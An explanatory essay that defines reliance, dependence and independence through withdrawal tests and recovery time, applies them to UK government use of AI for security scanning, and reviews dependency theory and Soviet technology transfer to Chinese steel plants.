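# When using a stronger partner's capabilities builds independence rather than dependence

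## What independence means and how to measure it

States, organisations and individuals often use a stronger partner's capabilities for work they cannot yet do, or cannot do as well, alone. For example, a government may hire a foreign firm to build and run its first power station, a ministry may draft its budget with donor-funded advisers, or a company may use an AI system for much of its programming. The weaker party often hopes to do the work independently later. Sometimes it succeeds, but sometimes, after years of help, it can do less unaided than when it started. Economists have argued for decades over why these outcomes differ in relations between rich and poor countries, and institutions in rich countries now face the same problem with AI.

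The British government, for example, has used frontier models, the most capable AI systems available at the time, to search its own published code for security flaws. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) reports that in one month staff from nine public bodies made 407 findings, some already known, and fixed every critical one. Using the models cost £13,000. By October two pilots had helped to find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Chapman's *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences* (2026) reports 1,352 findings across 18 departments by December, and a further £24 million to extend the work.

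The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wants Britain to become one of the hardest countries to attack with AI. Whether the programme helps achieve this depends partly on what the departments could do if they lost access to the models. The published figures do not show this, because they measure what staff and models achieved together.

### Reliance, dependence and independence

Reliance is the gap between what the weaker party achieves with the stronger partner's help and what it could achieve alone. The weaker party is dependent if losing the partner would leave its needs unmet and it could not find or build a replacement in time. It is independent if it could meet its own needs, or replace the partner in time, once the help stopped.

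Someone can accept help and still be independent in this sense. A bakery that buys all its flour from one mill relies on that mill completely, but it is still independent of it if five other mills would deliver by the end of the week. If those other mills close, the bakery becomes dependent on its supplier, even though it buys as much flour as before.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, draws a similar line for individual users. It does not count long and intensive use as dependency if the user still functions independently, nor does it count a preference for AI over other resources that are still available and work. The study covers emotional as well as practical dependence, so not all of its criteria apply to a government department, but heavy use is poor evidence of dependence in either setting. Research on human decisions with AI often uses "reliance"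 in another sense, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as whether a person accepts or rejects a particular piece of AI advice. An analyst who sensibly rejects half of a model's suggestions may still be unable to do the job without it.

In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) proposes three classes of AI component for British financial firms. A component is "substitutable" if the firm could adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort and delay. It is "degradable" if the service could fall back on a reduced or manual process for as long as the firm can tolerate. It is "irreducible" if the service fails along with the component, and only this class makes the firm dependent. A component's class can change even if the AI stays the same. One of Shelby's examples is a chat assistant that answers customers' queries at a firm with a staffed contact centre. The assistant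 is degradable until the firm, to save money, shrinks the contact centre below the size that the fallback requires.

The models used in the British pilots look fairly easy to replace. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre found that many frontier and near-frontier models scan code about equally well inside a well-designed process. A department that can switch models is in a much better position than one whose tools depend on a single developer, because access can end for reasons unrelated to its work. In June 2026 the US administration directed the AI developer Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). A foreign agency that had built everything on those two models would have needed a replacement immediately.

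### Three quantities

Three numbers make these definitions usable. Capacity alone, A, is how much of a task the weaker party can do if the partner's help stops today. Output with the partner, W, is how much it does with that help. N is how much it needs to do. Reliance is W − A. Cover alone, the share of the need that the weaker party can meet without help, is A/N.

An earlier version of the distinction between W and A comes from educational psychology. In *Partners in Cognition* (1991), Salomon, Perkins and Globerson separated effects "with" a technology, which occur while a person works with a machine, from effects "of" it, which show up afterwards, when the person works without it. A pocket calculator has a large effect while someone is using it, and might leave them with a better or worse feel for numbers. Effects "with" appear in W, and effects "of" appear as changes in A over time.

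A hypothetical agency clears a security case by finding, confirming and fixing a flaw in its own systems. It clears 40 cases a week without AI and 90 with it, and it needs to clear 50. The table shows its position at the start and two possible positions two years later, each with the need unchanged and doubled.

| Position | Alone (A) | With AI (W) | Needed (N) | Reliance (W − A) | Cover alone (A/N) |
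|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 90 | 50 | 50 | 80% |
| Case 1 | 60 | 120 | 50 | 60 | 120% |
| Case 1, need doubled | 60 | 120 | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Case 2 | 25 | 120 | 50 | 95 | 50% |
| Case 2, need doubled | 25 | 120 | 100 | 95 | 25% |

A minister who sees only the weekly total sees 120 in every later row. But in case 1 the staff have learned from the work and could now meet the original need without AI, while in case 2 they have lost more than a third of what they could once do. Gan and Gan (2026) make the general point in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that a single score taken while the tool is present cannot show whether people are learning from it or losing skill. Case 2 also fits the warning sign in *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) of assisted output rising while unaided performance weakens.

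Reliance is a poor guide too. It grows from 50 to 60 in case 1, even though the agency can do more alone, because AI has added more to W than learning has added to A. Reliance also doesn't measure the harm of losing the partner. If the AI disappeared in case 1 with the need still at 50, output would halve, but the agency would still clear ten more cases a week than it needed to. The work left undone after a withdrawal is N − A when that is positive, regardless of W.

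N can also change. The US Government Accountability Office's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes how AI magnifies the reach of familiar cyberattacks, so an agency may have to clear more cases each year to stay as safe as it was. If the need doubles to 100 cases a week, the abler agency of case 1 covers 60% of it alone, down from 80% at the start. The share it covers alone rises only when A grows by a larger factor than N. A grew by half while N doubled, so the agency would have had to reach 80 cases a week unaided to keep covering 80%.

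### The withdrawal test

W is easy to observe because it is what the organisation does every week. Finding A requires a withdrawal test, which is a real or staged end to the partner's help, used to see what the weaker party can do alone. An outage or a cancelled contract is a real withdrawal, but by the time it reveals a weakness, the organisation is already suffering from it.

Gan and Gan propose a staged test that suits staff who check work for errors. The same people judge comparable cases with and without the tool. The cases are new to them, and independent experts have already determined the right answers. Where real errors are too rare, the tester plants known ones. The scoring counts false alarms as well as misses, since a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The cases should also resemble those that staff would face if they lost the tool, because a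 tool that fails when the work changes will leave them with unfamiliar problems.

Signal detection theory, the standard statistical treatment of telling real signals from noise, turns such results into an estimate of what each side contributes. Its sensitivity index is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. When sources of evidence are independent, the squares of their d′ values add. In one of Gan and Gan's illustrations, reviewers with a false-alarm rate of 5% catch 91.1% of errors with an automated checker and 50.0% without it. Their d′ is 2.993 with the checker and 1.645 without, and the squares are 8.96 and 2.71. The checker therefore contributes 6.25 and the people 2.71. A test with 100 flawed and 100 clean cases estimates the unaided d′ to within a standard error of about 0.25. That is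 enough to reveal a gap this wide, though too coarse to catch a small loss of skill from one period to the next.

The tester has to set the task and the standard of work beforehand. In the British pilot, models flagged possible flaws faster than people could check them, and every confirmed flaw still had to go through the usual repair process. A department might therefore depend on AI to find flaws but hardly at all to fix them. The standard matters because people can often keep up by being less selective. In another of Gan and Gan's illustrations, an organisation that has just lost its checker catches 21.5% of errors at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 50.6% if it accepts a rate of 20%.

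Many organisations have a plan for this situation but have never tried it. Shelby argues that a manual fallback counts only if it has staff who can still do the work without the AI and who practise often enough to stay able. Some older industries already require regular practice. To keep active status, a US nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter and pass an operating test every year. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Gan and Gan suggest similar minimums for people who check the work of AI, but they would base the amount of practice on the error rate the organisation is prepared to accept rather than on a fixed number of hours.

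### Time to recover

Measuring independence includes tracking how long output takes to recover, as well as how far it falls on the first day without the partner. Two organisations can suffer the same initial drop, but one may recover in a month while the other takes years.

Suppose the agency in case 2 loses its AI while it needs to clear 50 cases a week. Without the AI it clears only 25, so the backlog grows by 25 a week. If the agency can bring in another developer's model within four weeks, the backlog reaches 100 cases. With the new model it handles 120 cases a week and clears the backlog in less than two weeks. If it has no substitute and its staff need fifty weeks of steady improvement to get back to 50 cases a week, the backlog reaches about 625, and by then they are only just keeping pace with new cases. The immediate drop is the same in both scenarios, but by the definition above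 the agency is independent in the first, provided it can tolerate four weeks of delay, and dependent in the second.

The agency should put a number on that proviso before the help stops. British financial regulators already require firms to set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, which is the longest or most extensive disruption the firm could accept. Shelby proposes that firms also set a tolerance for wrong answers, because an AI system can keep responding promptly while its answers get worse, and firms then lose part of the help without any announcement.

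Gan and Gan simulate how organisations with checkers of different quality recover when the checker fails. The organisation with the weakest checker catches 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. The one with the strongest checker keeps up no routine practice, and its catch rate falls from 99.3% to 21.5%. Retraining begins at once in the simulation, and after ten periods the first organisation catches 77.8% of errors and the second 71.5%. Most of the damage comes early, so a good retraining programme does little for an organisation that cannot tolerate many missed errors at first. The simulation uses assumed rates of learning and forgetting, so it shows how this pattern can arise, but an organisation would have to measure its own rates.

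Training also takes time to have any effect, so an organisation whose people lose skill each period must start with more than it needs. If a share q of skill survives each period and new training takes effect only after L periods, the starting stock must be the required amount divided by q raised to the power L − 1. With a loss of 10% per period and a delay of four periods, an organisation that needs a stock of 1 must start with about 1.37. This figure would change if help arrived sooner, or if working by hand during the interruption kept people in practice, as it probably would for the agency's staff.

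*AI Debris* (2026) argues that old skills often will not come back by themselves once a system has gone, because the organisation may lack skilled staff, have lost knowledge that nobody wrote down, and no longer trust its own people's judgement. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) similarly warns that firms can keep up their output while losing their capacity to recover. An agency still has to run the test to find out how long its own recovery would take.

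Letting A fall can be reasonable, because keeping skill in reserve costs money. Over a long run that includes interruptions, the simulated organisation with the strongest checker misses 8.8% of errors, while the one with the weakest misses 15.0%. During the interruptions alone, the organisation with the strongest checker does worse, missing 41.3% against 23.0%. Keeping enough skill to catch half of all errors at any moment would add about 15% to its costs. An agency has good reason to pay for that skill if it faces an attacker who can wait for the day the tool fails.

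### Countries, organisations and staff

A, W and N are measured for a particular person or group, and the choice can change the answer. Suppose the agency starts with ten analysts who each clear four cases a week unaided, for a total of 40. Two years later it has twenty analysts who each clear three unaided, for a total of 60. The agency has become more independent, although each analyst is less able. The opposite happens when analysts learn a great deal from working with AI and then leave for better-paid jobs. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* points out that expertise may also be concentrated in a few people. Averages can hide this weakness, and two resignations could be enough for the agency to lose that expertise.

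Organisations can also hold know-how that no single employee has. One department in the British pilot turned an audit of hundreds of services into five reusable sets of instructions for Anthropic's model Claude. A new recruit can now repeat the audit consistently. Only a withdrawal test would show whether that recruit could do it without Claude, working from the same written method.

A country's independence can be lower or higher than the independence of its individual organisations suggests. Each of eighteen departments might reasonably plan to replace a lost model by hiring the same security contractor, which could serve two of them at a time. Each plan would work on its own, but they would fail if all the departments needed the contractor at once. Shelby describes the same effect among banks that build on a handful of AI providers, where individually sensible choices create a weakness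 that no single firm can see. But if a country trains enough specialists and can move them quickly, even a small agency with almost no capacity of its own can get through an interruption.

Several mechanisms raise or lower these quantities. A partner may share its know-how or withhold it, and it charges for its help. Learners may get a protected period in which to practise, or outsiders may do the work for them, and skills that people delegate may fade. Control over access affects whether the help can stop and on what terms, and the durability of what the two sides have built affects how much remains afterwards. Meanwhile, the partner keeps improving at its own pace, which can raise how much the weaker party needs to be able to do.

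## Dependency theory and its critics

Dependency theorists, writing mostly in and about Latin America from the late 1940s, argued that a poor country's ties to richer ones can keep it weak even if it makes no mistakes. Other explanations of why a country stays poor often start from something it does badly, such as running its economy or its schools.

In *Beyond the Stereotype*, Kvangraven (2020) treats dependency theory as a family of theories that differ on much but share the hypothesis that capitalism tends to widen the gap between a "centre" of industrial countries and a "periphery" that deals with them from a weaker position. Dependency theorists regard catching up as unlikely and difficult, though not impossible. They use "dependence" to mean more than an inability to cope when help stops. The word can cover almost any way in which growth in one economy limits another's choices, and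 critics later asked whether so broad a term could explain anything.

### Prices and the gains from trade

In May 1950 Raúl Prebisch and Hans Singer, two economists working for the United Nations, each published an English version of the argument now known as the Prebisch–Singer thesis. The thesis, as stated in *The Origins and Interpretation of the Prebisch-Singer Thesis* (Toye and Toye, 2003), is that the prices of primary products (food and raw materials) fall over the long run relative to those of manufactured goods. A country that sells coffee and buys tractors must then sell more coffee over time to buy the same tractor.

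Prebisch (1950), in *The Economic Development of Latin America and its principal problems*, argued that the periphery had received far less of the benefit of rising industrial productivity than the industrial countries had. The accepted view had been that a coffee-exporting country needed no industry of its own, because the foreign goods it bought would get cheaper as the factories making them became more productive.

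One reason is the income elasticity of demand, the percentage by which demand for a good rises when income rises by 1%. People who become richer spend little of the extra money on food and much of it on manufactures. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 for food and 1.5 for manufactures, and incomes everywhere grow by 3% a year. Demand for food then grows by 1.5% a year and demand for manufactures by 4.5%. If the supply of both grows by 3%, food becomes cheaper relative to manufactures.

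Even if prices hold steady, trade limits the food exporter's growth. Its exports grow by 1.5% a year, while its imports of manufactures grow one and a half times as fast as its income. Unless it borrows abroad or finds something else to sell, it can keep its trade in balance only by growing at 1% a year while its customers grow at 3%. This happens without anyone making a mistake, and better farming could even make it worse, because the price would fall if every exporter sold more food at once.

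Prebisch and Singer also pointed to differences in how markets work. In the industrial countries, a few large firms and well-organised workers could keep prices and wages from falling during a slump. Producers in the periphery competed with one another, so their prices and wages fell, and their workers bore most of the loss.

Later price studies have given the thesis partial support. Harvey, Kellard and colleagues (2010), in *The Prebisch-Singer Hypothesis*, followed 25 commodities from the seventeenth century to the twenty-first and found a significant downward trend in 11, over all or part of the period. Kvangraven cites research that finds falling relative prices for the periphery's exports even now that many of them are manufactures. This suggests that the problem comes from selling what many others can also make, and that opening factories is not enough to escape it.

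Relative prices don't fully measure what a country gains from trade, however. A modern tractor does more than one from 1950, and price indices capture such improvements poorly. Relative prices also leave out changes in how much a country sells. If the price of its exports falls by 20% relative to its imports while the volume it sells rises by 50%, its exports buy 20% more imports than before. Economists call this purchasing power the income terms of trade, and according to Kvangraven, both Prebisch and Singer thought it mattered more to poor countries than the price ratio they are remembered for.

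Neither Singer nor Prebisch wanted poor countries to withdraw from the world economy. Singer explained three decades later, in *The Terms of Trade Controversy and the Evolution of Soft Financing*, that he had disputed how the gains from trade were distributed but had never denied that both sides were likely to gain. Prebisch wanted Latin America to trade more and to use foreign investment to raise productivity, and he rejected replacing every import with domestic production whatever the cost. Originally, then, they argued for borrowing capability from the centre and using it to build industry.

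### Frank and the wartime factories

Andre Gunder Frank, a German-born economist who worked in Chile in the 1960s, thought that economic ties to richer countries were themselves harmful to poorer ones. In *The Development of Underdevelopment* (1966), he argued that today's rich countries had once been undeveloped but never underdeveloped, because underdevelopment results from a richer region drawing a poorer one into its economy. He built on the work of the American economist Paul Baran, who held that foreign firms dominated markets in poor countries and sent abroad the surplus that might have paid for new industry. In Frank's account, the surplus passes from the mine or plantation to the provincial town, then to the national capital and finally overseas.

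Frank predicted from this that poor countries should develop fastest when their ties to the centre are weakest. He pointed to the two world wars and the Depression of the 1930s, when Latin America could import less and its own industry grew. He also predicted that the poorest regions today should be those that once had the closest ties, and pointed to places such as the Brazilian Northeast, formerly a great sugar exporter.

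The wars and the Depression were in effect withdrawal tests, and they revealed more capacity than normal trade had suggested. Prebisch found them encouraging too. But a factory that replaced imports in 1942 may well have used machines and skills acquired from abroad in the 1920s. The episodes show that an interruption can bring unused capacity into use, but not that earlier contact had reduced that capacity. Prebisch also observed that industries set up in an emergency had often used scarce capital inefficiently, so some might not have lasted once imports returned.

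Singer had worked on the Brazilian Northeast and explained part of its trouble differently. Brazil kept its currency overvalued, which reduced what the region's exporters earned, while tariffs raised the price of the manufactured goods they bought from São Paulo. Brazil's own decisions were therefore helping to keep the region poor, and São Paulo's manufacturers profited from them. A country can become less dependent on foreign factories while still leaving one of its own regions in much the same position.

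### Industry without control of technology

By the late 1960s, factories were spreading through Brazil, Mexico and Argentina, which was hard to reconcile with a simple reading of Frank. Fernando Henrique Cardoso, a sociologist who later became president of Brazil, and his Chilean colleague Enzo Faletto argued in *Dependency and Development in Latin America* (1969) that growth and dependence can rise together. Foreign firms build plants to serve the local market, and output and employment grow, but the technology and the main decisions stay abroad. The extent of this varies by country, depending on which local groups hold power and what bargains they strike with foreign firms.

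In *Dependent Development* (1979), the American sociologist Peter Evans studied such bargains in Brazil. He described a "triple alliance" of multinational companies, the Brazilian state and large local firms. The multinationals had technology, the state controlled access to the market and could finance basic industries, and local firms brought political connections and knowledge of the country. All three gained from rapid growth, but most Brazilians benefited little, and the multinationals had little reason to move their research out of their home countries.

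In a foreign-owned car plant, thousands of local workers learn to run and repair the line. If the parent company left, the country might be able to keep building the current model, but it would have nobody who could design the next one. Whether the plant has made the country more independent therefore depends on whether the goal is to make this car or to stay in the car business.

Kvangraven gives Indonesia as a more recent case. Manufacturing grew from about 9% of the economy in 1960 to 24% in 2012, and the country successfully moved from exporting logs to making plywood. But much of the boom in manufactured exports between 1980 and 1992 came from Japanese companies that used Indonesia as an export base, following their own plans and relying on Japanese technology. Indonesia remained a net importer of advanced technology. It produced much more with its partner, and its capacity to produce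 alone presumably grew too, in plywood and routine factory work, but by much less than one would infer from the export figures.

### Warren and Lall

Bill Warren, a British Marxist, thought dependency theorists had the direction of change wrong. In a 1973 article, *Imperialism and Capitalist Industrialization*, he argued that foreign capital was quickly industrializing the Third World. He expected industry to create local capitalists and stronger states, which could bargain with rival foreign powers and become less dependent. Warren expected imperialism to undermine itself, as O'Leary and McEachern put it in *Capitalist Recession and Industrialisation in the Third World*.

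Warren's critics accepted many of his facts. Emmanuel, in *Myths of Development versus Myths of Underdevelopment*, replied that his own work had already acknowledged the fast industrial growth, but he thought Warren's main argument was misconceived. Lipietz, in *Marx or Rostow*, agreed that industry was spreading rapidly, though not in every country or as smoothly as Warren implied. MERIP's *Warren's Revision of the Marxist Critique* (1983) made the more damaging objection that Warren had not separated industry brought by foreign powers from industry with other origins. If a government built a steelworks to need foreigners less, its output would count in Warren's favour, though it would be poor evidence that foreign capital spreads industry by itself. Frank's use of wartime factories to support the opposite conclusion has the same weakness, because the growth was real but its cause is in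 doubt.

In *Is 'dependence' a useful concept in analysing underdevelopment?* (1975), the economist Sanjaya Lall set two conditions for the concept to be useful. Dependent countries must have features that other countries lack, and those features must be shown to harm their development. Lall thought the literature met neither condition. Canada and Belgium relied more on foreign investment than India or Pakistan did, yet nobody called them dependent. Calling only the poor countries dependent and then explaining their poverty by their dependence is circular. In *Dependence and Underdevelopment* (1981), Lall recalled that he had set out to write a working definition and ended up with a critique, although he shared many of the school's basic beliefs.

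Kvangraven concedes that the charge of circularity fits some of the literature, including a passage in which Frank treats reliance on exports as a mark of dependence, though many rich countries also rely on them. She argues that most dependency theorists did offer causes. They looked at what a country produces, who owns the production, and outside constraints such as having to borrow in a foreign currency. That answers the charge, but Lall's second condition still has to be met case by case.

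When dependence is defined by what would happen if the partner left, poverty is no longer part of the definition, so a researcher can ask whether dependence causes poverty. The definition also applies product by product, so Canada may depend on a foreign supplier for one product but not for another.

### South Korea and Taiwan

Many critics regarded South Korea and Taiwan as decisive evidence against the claim that close contact with the centre keeps the periphery weak. Both were poor in 1950 and used foreign technology heavily, yet they became rich industrial economies with leading firms of their own.

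Dependency theorists reply that South Korea and Taiwan had unusual advantages. Japan, which ruled Korea until 1945, wanted industry there to support its expansion into China. After Korean protests in 1919, it included local businessmen in its plans, so Korea acquired an industrial class with close financial links to the state, while colonial rulers elsewhere mostly extracted raw materials. During the Cold War, South Korea's political importance gave it access to ample foreign finance. This let it import far more than its exports paid for through the 1960s and 1970s and escape the limit on growth that Prebisch's argument implies. Its allies also tolerated its protected markets. Taiwan, another former Japanese colony, received large-scale American aid for similar reasons. Evans concluded in 1994 that East Asia confirmed Cardoso's version of the theory more than it contradicted it.

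This reply has some force, because few countries can choose to be on the front line of a cold war. But Kvangraven's own evidence suggests that political favour was not enough. Indonesia also mattered to the West, had oil revenues, received substantial Western aid and was the leading recipient of Japanese aid and loans. South Korea bought foreign licences as part of an effort to keep ownership in Korean hands and end its reliance on foreign technology, whereas Indonesia's export boom depended on factories controlled by Japanese companies. Two countries do not settle the matter, but here how each country used its partner's help seems to have mattered at least as much as how much help it received.

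The reply also makes the theory harder to refute, because a theorist can count every country that stays poor as support and every country that grows rich as an exception. The special conditions are useful only if someone specifies them beforehand and then checks whether countries without them fail.

### What a test would have to show

Frank and Warren disagree most sharply about whether contact with a stronger partner raises a country's capacity to produce on its own. A before-and-after comparison is not enough to settle this, because it doesn't show what would have happened without the contact. Suppose an industry could meet 40% of the country's needs unaided before a foreign firm arrived and 60% twenty years later. The rise would seem to support Warren, but if the industry would have reached 80% without the firm, the contact held it back by 20 points and Frank would be right.

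Nobody can observe how an industry would have developed without foreign firms, so researchers have to approximate it, for example by following similar industries that had more and less contact with them. Kvangraven reports that many dependency theorists think statistical comparisons of countries at a single moment cannot test claims about relationships that change over time. This objection is fair, but it does not rule out studies that follow the same industries for decades.

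An unequal split of the gains is weak evidence of growing dependence unless it leaves the weaker party too little to invest, which was Prebisch's worry. Suppose two governments each sign a mining contract that yields $100 million a year in profit. One keeps $50 million and spends $5 million of it on training engineers and geologists. The other keeps only $20 million but spends $15 million on training. The second government got the worse deal, but it may well be able to run a mine by itself sooner.

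It also matters who in the weaker country profits from the tie. An importer who earns a commission on every foreign machine has a reason to oppose a local machine industry, and so does an official whose budget comes from the foreign partner. The Brazilian economist Celso Furtado emphasised the tastes of the wealthy, who wanted the same goods as rich people abroad and spent money on them that could have gone into industry. A researcher can look for such interests by asking who would lose if a domestic replacement appeared, and whether those people have tried to stop it. In South Korea, businessmen stood to gain from national ownership, which may be one reason the policy survived.

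### Dependency theory applied to AI

In 2025 and 2026 many writers applied these ideas to AI. The broadest survey, *A Comprehensive and Critical Literature Review of Dependency Theory* (2025), draws on 183 sources and finds a new "digital dependency" in which poorer countries supply data and cheap digital labour in exchange for access to software and platforms that companies in the United States and China control. The number of sources is less impressive than it looks, because the review included only work that engaged with dependency theory or a similar critical framework. It would have excluded an ordinary study of how local engineers learned their trade from a foreign cloud company.

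Some of the strongest claims have the least evidence behind them. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) asserts that adopting technology has frequently reinforced dependency in the global South, and cites a work from 2007 in support. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) describes a "technological colonialism" in which countries are compelled to adopt foreign systems, and cites research showing that these systems learn largely from Western data. That research gives good reason to expect the systems to work less well elsewhere, but it doesn't show that countries are compelled to adopt them. Khauaja (2026), in *La IA en el Sur Global*, claims that rich countries must keep poor ones technologically underdeveloped to get cheap labour and data. He relies on other scholars' studies of Brazilians who do badly paid and insecure work labelling data for AI systems. Those studies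 are evidence about who captures the gains, but they don't establish that rich countries need the workers' countries to stay behind. A company that buys cheap labelling might earn more if those countries grew richer and more people there could buy its models.

The Argentine economist Cecilia Rikap makes a more developed case in *Teoría de la dependencia digital* (2026). *Una lectura para la construcción de soberanía científica y tecnológica* (San Román, 2026) summarises her argument that the centre now consists of a few companies, led by Amazon, Microsoft and Google, together with their home states. They absorb knowledge that universities, start-ups and public bodies produce, and rent the results back. *Reseña de Teoría de la dependencia digital* (Ferullo, 2026) emphasises cloud computing, the rented data centres that run other organisations' software. The three companies hold more than 65%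 of the world cloud market, according to *Insisto con lo de Europa como periferia*, El Cronista's profile of Rikap. Even projects meant as alternatives use their clouds. Sixty institutions from fifteen countries developed Latam-GPT, a Latin American language model, on Amazon's cloud. Mercado Libre, the region's big online marketplace, also runs on Amazon's cloud and pays more as it grows.

These examples establish reliance, but not dependence. Mercado Libre's rising bill is weak evidence of who captures the gains, since its own profits may be rising faster. The institutions behind Latam-GPT may also have learned how to assemble data and train a model, and they would keep that knowledge if Amazon withdrew. To show dependence, one would need to know how long each customer would take to switch providers and which alternatives it had. Switching from Amazon to Google might protect a customer against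 a price rise, but not against a US government order that bound both companies.

Rikap told El Cronista that governments could operate without the big technology companies but no longer know how to. She is claiming that only their capacity has fallen, and testing this would require comparing what public technical staff can do now with what they could do before. She also said that no state had achieved real digital sovereignty, but her book urges governments to break with the digital giants. Without a successful case, it is hard to know whether a break would build capacity or just remove the companies' help.

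*Informational Sovereignty* (Ortiz-Freuler, 2026) comes closer to the measurement this argument needs. Ortiz-Freuler compiled more than 400 data points on the online infrastructure of 18 media outlets in six Latin American countries, covering 11 elements of their technology, and found considerable concentration among suppliers such as Alphabet and Meta. Researchers could extend this database by recording the available substitutes for each element and how long switching would take.

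*Bangladesh AI Readiness* (2026), which gathers views from universities, industry and government, finds that education prepares students more for global labour markets than for solving local problems, and that local expertise is seen as derivative. It calls this "epistemic dependency". But a graduate who can build AI systems adds to Bangladesh's capacity even if the syllabus came from abroad, provided she stays and finds work that uses the skill. Figures on where graduates go would therefore be better evidence of dependence than the origin of the course.

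*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) reaches a position close to Cardoso's. Spain and Chile both use AI actively and are getting better at governing it, but they still get chips, cloud services and the leading models from abroad. Such countries will keep using foreign AI for some time, so the terms of that use matter a great deal. In *Financing the AI Triad*, Velasco, Adan and colleagues (2026) warn that large funding commitments with unclear governance could deepen inequality instead of building lasting domestic capacity.

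*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) raises the same concern about a $200 million partnership that Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced in May 2026. The partnership offers programmes in poorer countries grants, technical support and credits for using AI models. The paper proposes that outsiders evaluate the funded systems, and that some of the money go into open evaluation tools that work with any company's model. A health ministry with such tools, and staff who knew how to run them, could judge a replacement for itself if the credits ran out.

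## How technology transfer leaves know-how behind, and what the partner charges

Economists have since found episodes that come close to the comparison Frank and Warren lacked. An accident or a cancelled contract left similar factories with different amounts of foreign help, and researchers followed them for years afterwards. How the factories fared depended heavily on whether they acquired only equipment or also know-how, the practical knowledge of how to run, repair and improve a technology.

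### Absorptive capacity

A country can buy a steel furnace and have it shipped within months. Know-how is harder to move, because people carry much of it in their heads. A manual gives the right temperature, but it may not explain what an experienced operator does when the ore is damp, or which noise means a bearing is about to fail. A buyer without this knowledge can run the furnace on an ordinary day, but will waste more material, wait for outside help when something breaks, and have little idea how to choose or design the next furnace.

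Teaching works only if the learner can follow it. In 1990 Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, who studied innovation in American firms, used the term "absorptive capacity" for an organisation's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the organisation already knows about related subjects. An engineer who understands the chemistry of steel can ask a visiting expert why a step matters, while someone who doesn't can only memorise the step. A firm's own research therefore produces inventions and also helps the firm use other people's. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may fail to notice an important development, and then find the next one harder to understand.

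Absorptive capacity also makes technology transfer hard to evaluate, because partners prefer able learners. *International Joint Ventures and Internal vs. External Technology Transfer* (2019), which covers every international joint venture in China from 1998 to 2007, finds that foreign investors tended to choose Chinese firms that were already larger, more productive and more likely to receive subsidies. If those firms later did well, an evaluation might credit the joint venture with strengths they already had. A fair test would compare learners who started out alike but got different help for reasons unrelated to their ability.

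### Soviet steel plants in China

The way China's 1950s alliance with the Soviet Union ended provided such a test. Giorcelli and Li (2026), in *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, used the internal records of 304 Chinese steel plants from 1949 to 2000. The plants belonged to the 156 Projects, a programme in which the Soviet Union helped China copy entire Soviet factories. Despite the name, the two governments eventually approved 139 projects. The programme was worth about $80 billion in 2020 prices, close to half of China's GDP in 1949, and steel took 45% of the investment.

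Under the plan, each plant would get both machinery and training. Soviet experts would spend about three years there, teaching science and the organisation of production to engineers, statistics and quality control to supervisors, and how to operate the new machines to technicians. The Soviet Union gave none of the aid as a grant. It charged world prices for machinery and lent China part of the money at 1% interest.

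Almost all the equipment and training arrived late. Soviet factories could not make enough equipment, and fires, floods and railway accidents destroyed some of what they made. Many of the machines were so new that the experts had to learn to use them before they could teach anyone else, and their translators took longer than expected to learn Chinese. Meanwhile, the Chinese plants opened with old domestic equipment. In July 1960, as the two governments quarrelled over politics and ideology, the Soviet Union suddenly withdrew its experts and stopped its deliveries. By that time, 98 of the steel plants had received machinery and training, 91 had received only machinery, and 115 had received neither.

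The Sino-Soviet split was an unusually thorough test of what China could do without its partner's help. The Soviet experts took their technical papers home, and a Western embargo that lasted until at least 1978 kept China from simply finding another supplier.

Three of the plants were meant to have copies of the same blast furnace works in Volgograd. The Soviet Union shipped furnaces to Baotou and Tangshan in 1957, but a fire destroyed the one intended for Taiyuan. The training team reached Baotou in 1958 but had to go home before visiting Tangshan. Gardner Clark, a specialist in the Soviet and Chinese steel industries, saw all three plants in the early 1960s. Baotou had systematic quality control and made good steel. Tangshan had the same modern furnace, but its workers were copying Soviet designs "without thinking" and scrapping an enormous amount of output. Taiyuan was still using equipment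 that looked to Clark like something from the 1930s.

The records of the other plants show a similar pattern. For the first two years, plants with only Soviet machinery produced no more than plants with old equipment, probably because their staff struggled to operate the Soviet machines. They then pulled ahead, and by the seventh year they were producing 12.0% more. After that the lead shrank, and after 20 years it was no longer statistically significant.

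Plants that also received training produced 7.9% more than the machinery-only plants after two years, 19.1% more after 20 and 48.7% more after 40. Their productivity, meaning output from a given amount of labour, equipment and materials, rose almost as much.

Better daily practice explains part of the difference. Soviet experts introduced a sampling method that cut the time to check the composition of hot metal from 50 minutes to two, so workers could correct a batch while they were still making it. The experts also taught planned maintenance. Plants that received the training had fewer unexpected stoppages, burned less coke for each ton of good metal and scrapped less steel.

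But good maintenance cannot explain why the trained plants' lead kept growing after the Soviet machines had become obsolete by the late 1960s. The new method, continuous casting, turns molten metal directly into pieces ready for rolling. China could import very little, so plants had to get the new equipment domestically or do without it. The Soviet training had encouraged plants to set up research laboratories, and the trained plants also opened schools for technicians and employed more engineers. They were much more likely to adopt continuous casting, and to develop and use another new process that blows oxygen through molten iron to remove carbon. Plants that had received only machinery were no more likely to adopt either process than plants that had received nothing from the Soviet Union. Training therefore helped plants replace the Soviet machines, which raised capacity only while they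 remained useful.

The trained plants still bought foreign goods after replacing the partner. Once China opened to Western trade after 1978, they imported about 15% less replacement machinery than the machinery-only plants did, but about 20% more equipment to work alongside their existing machinery. They also exported about a third more steel to the West.

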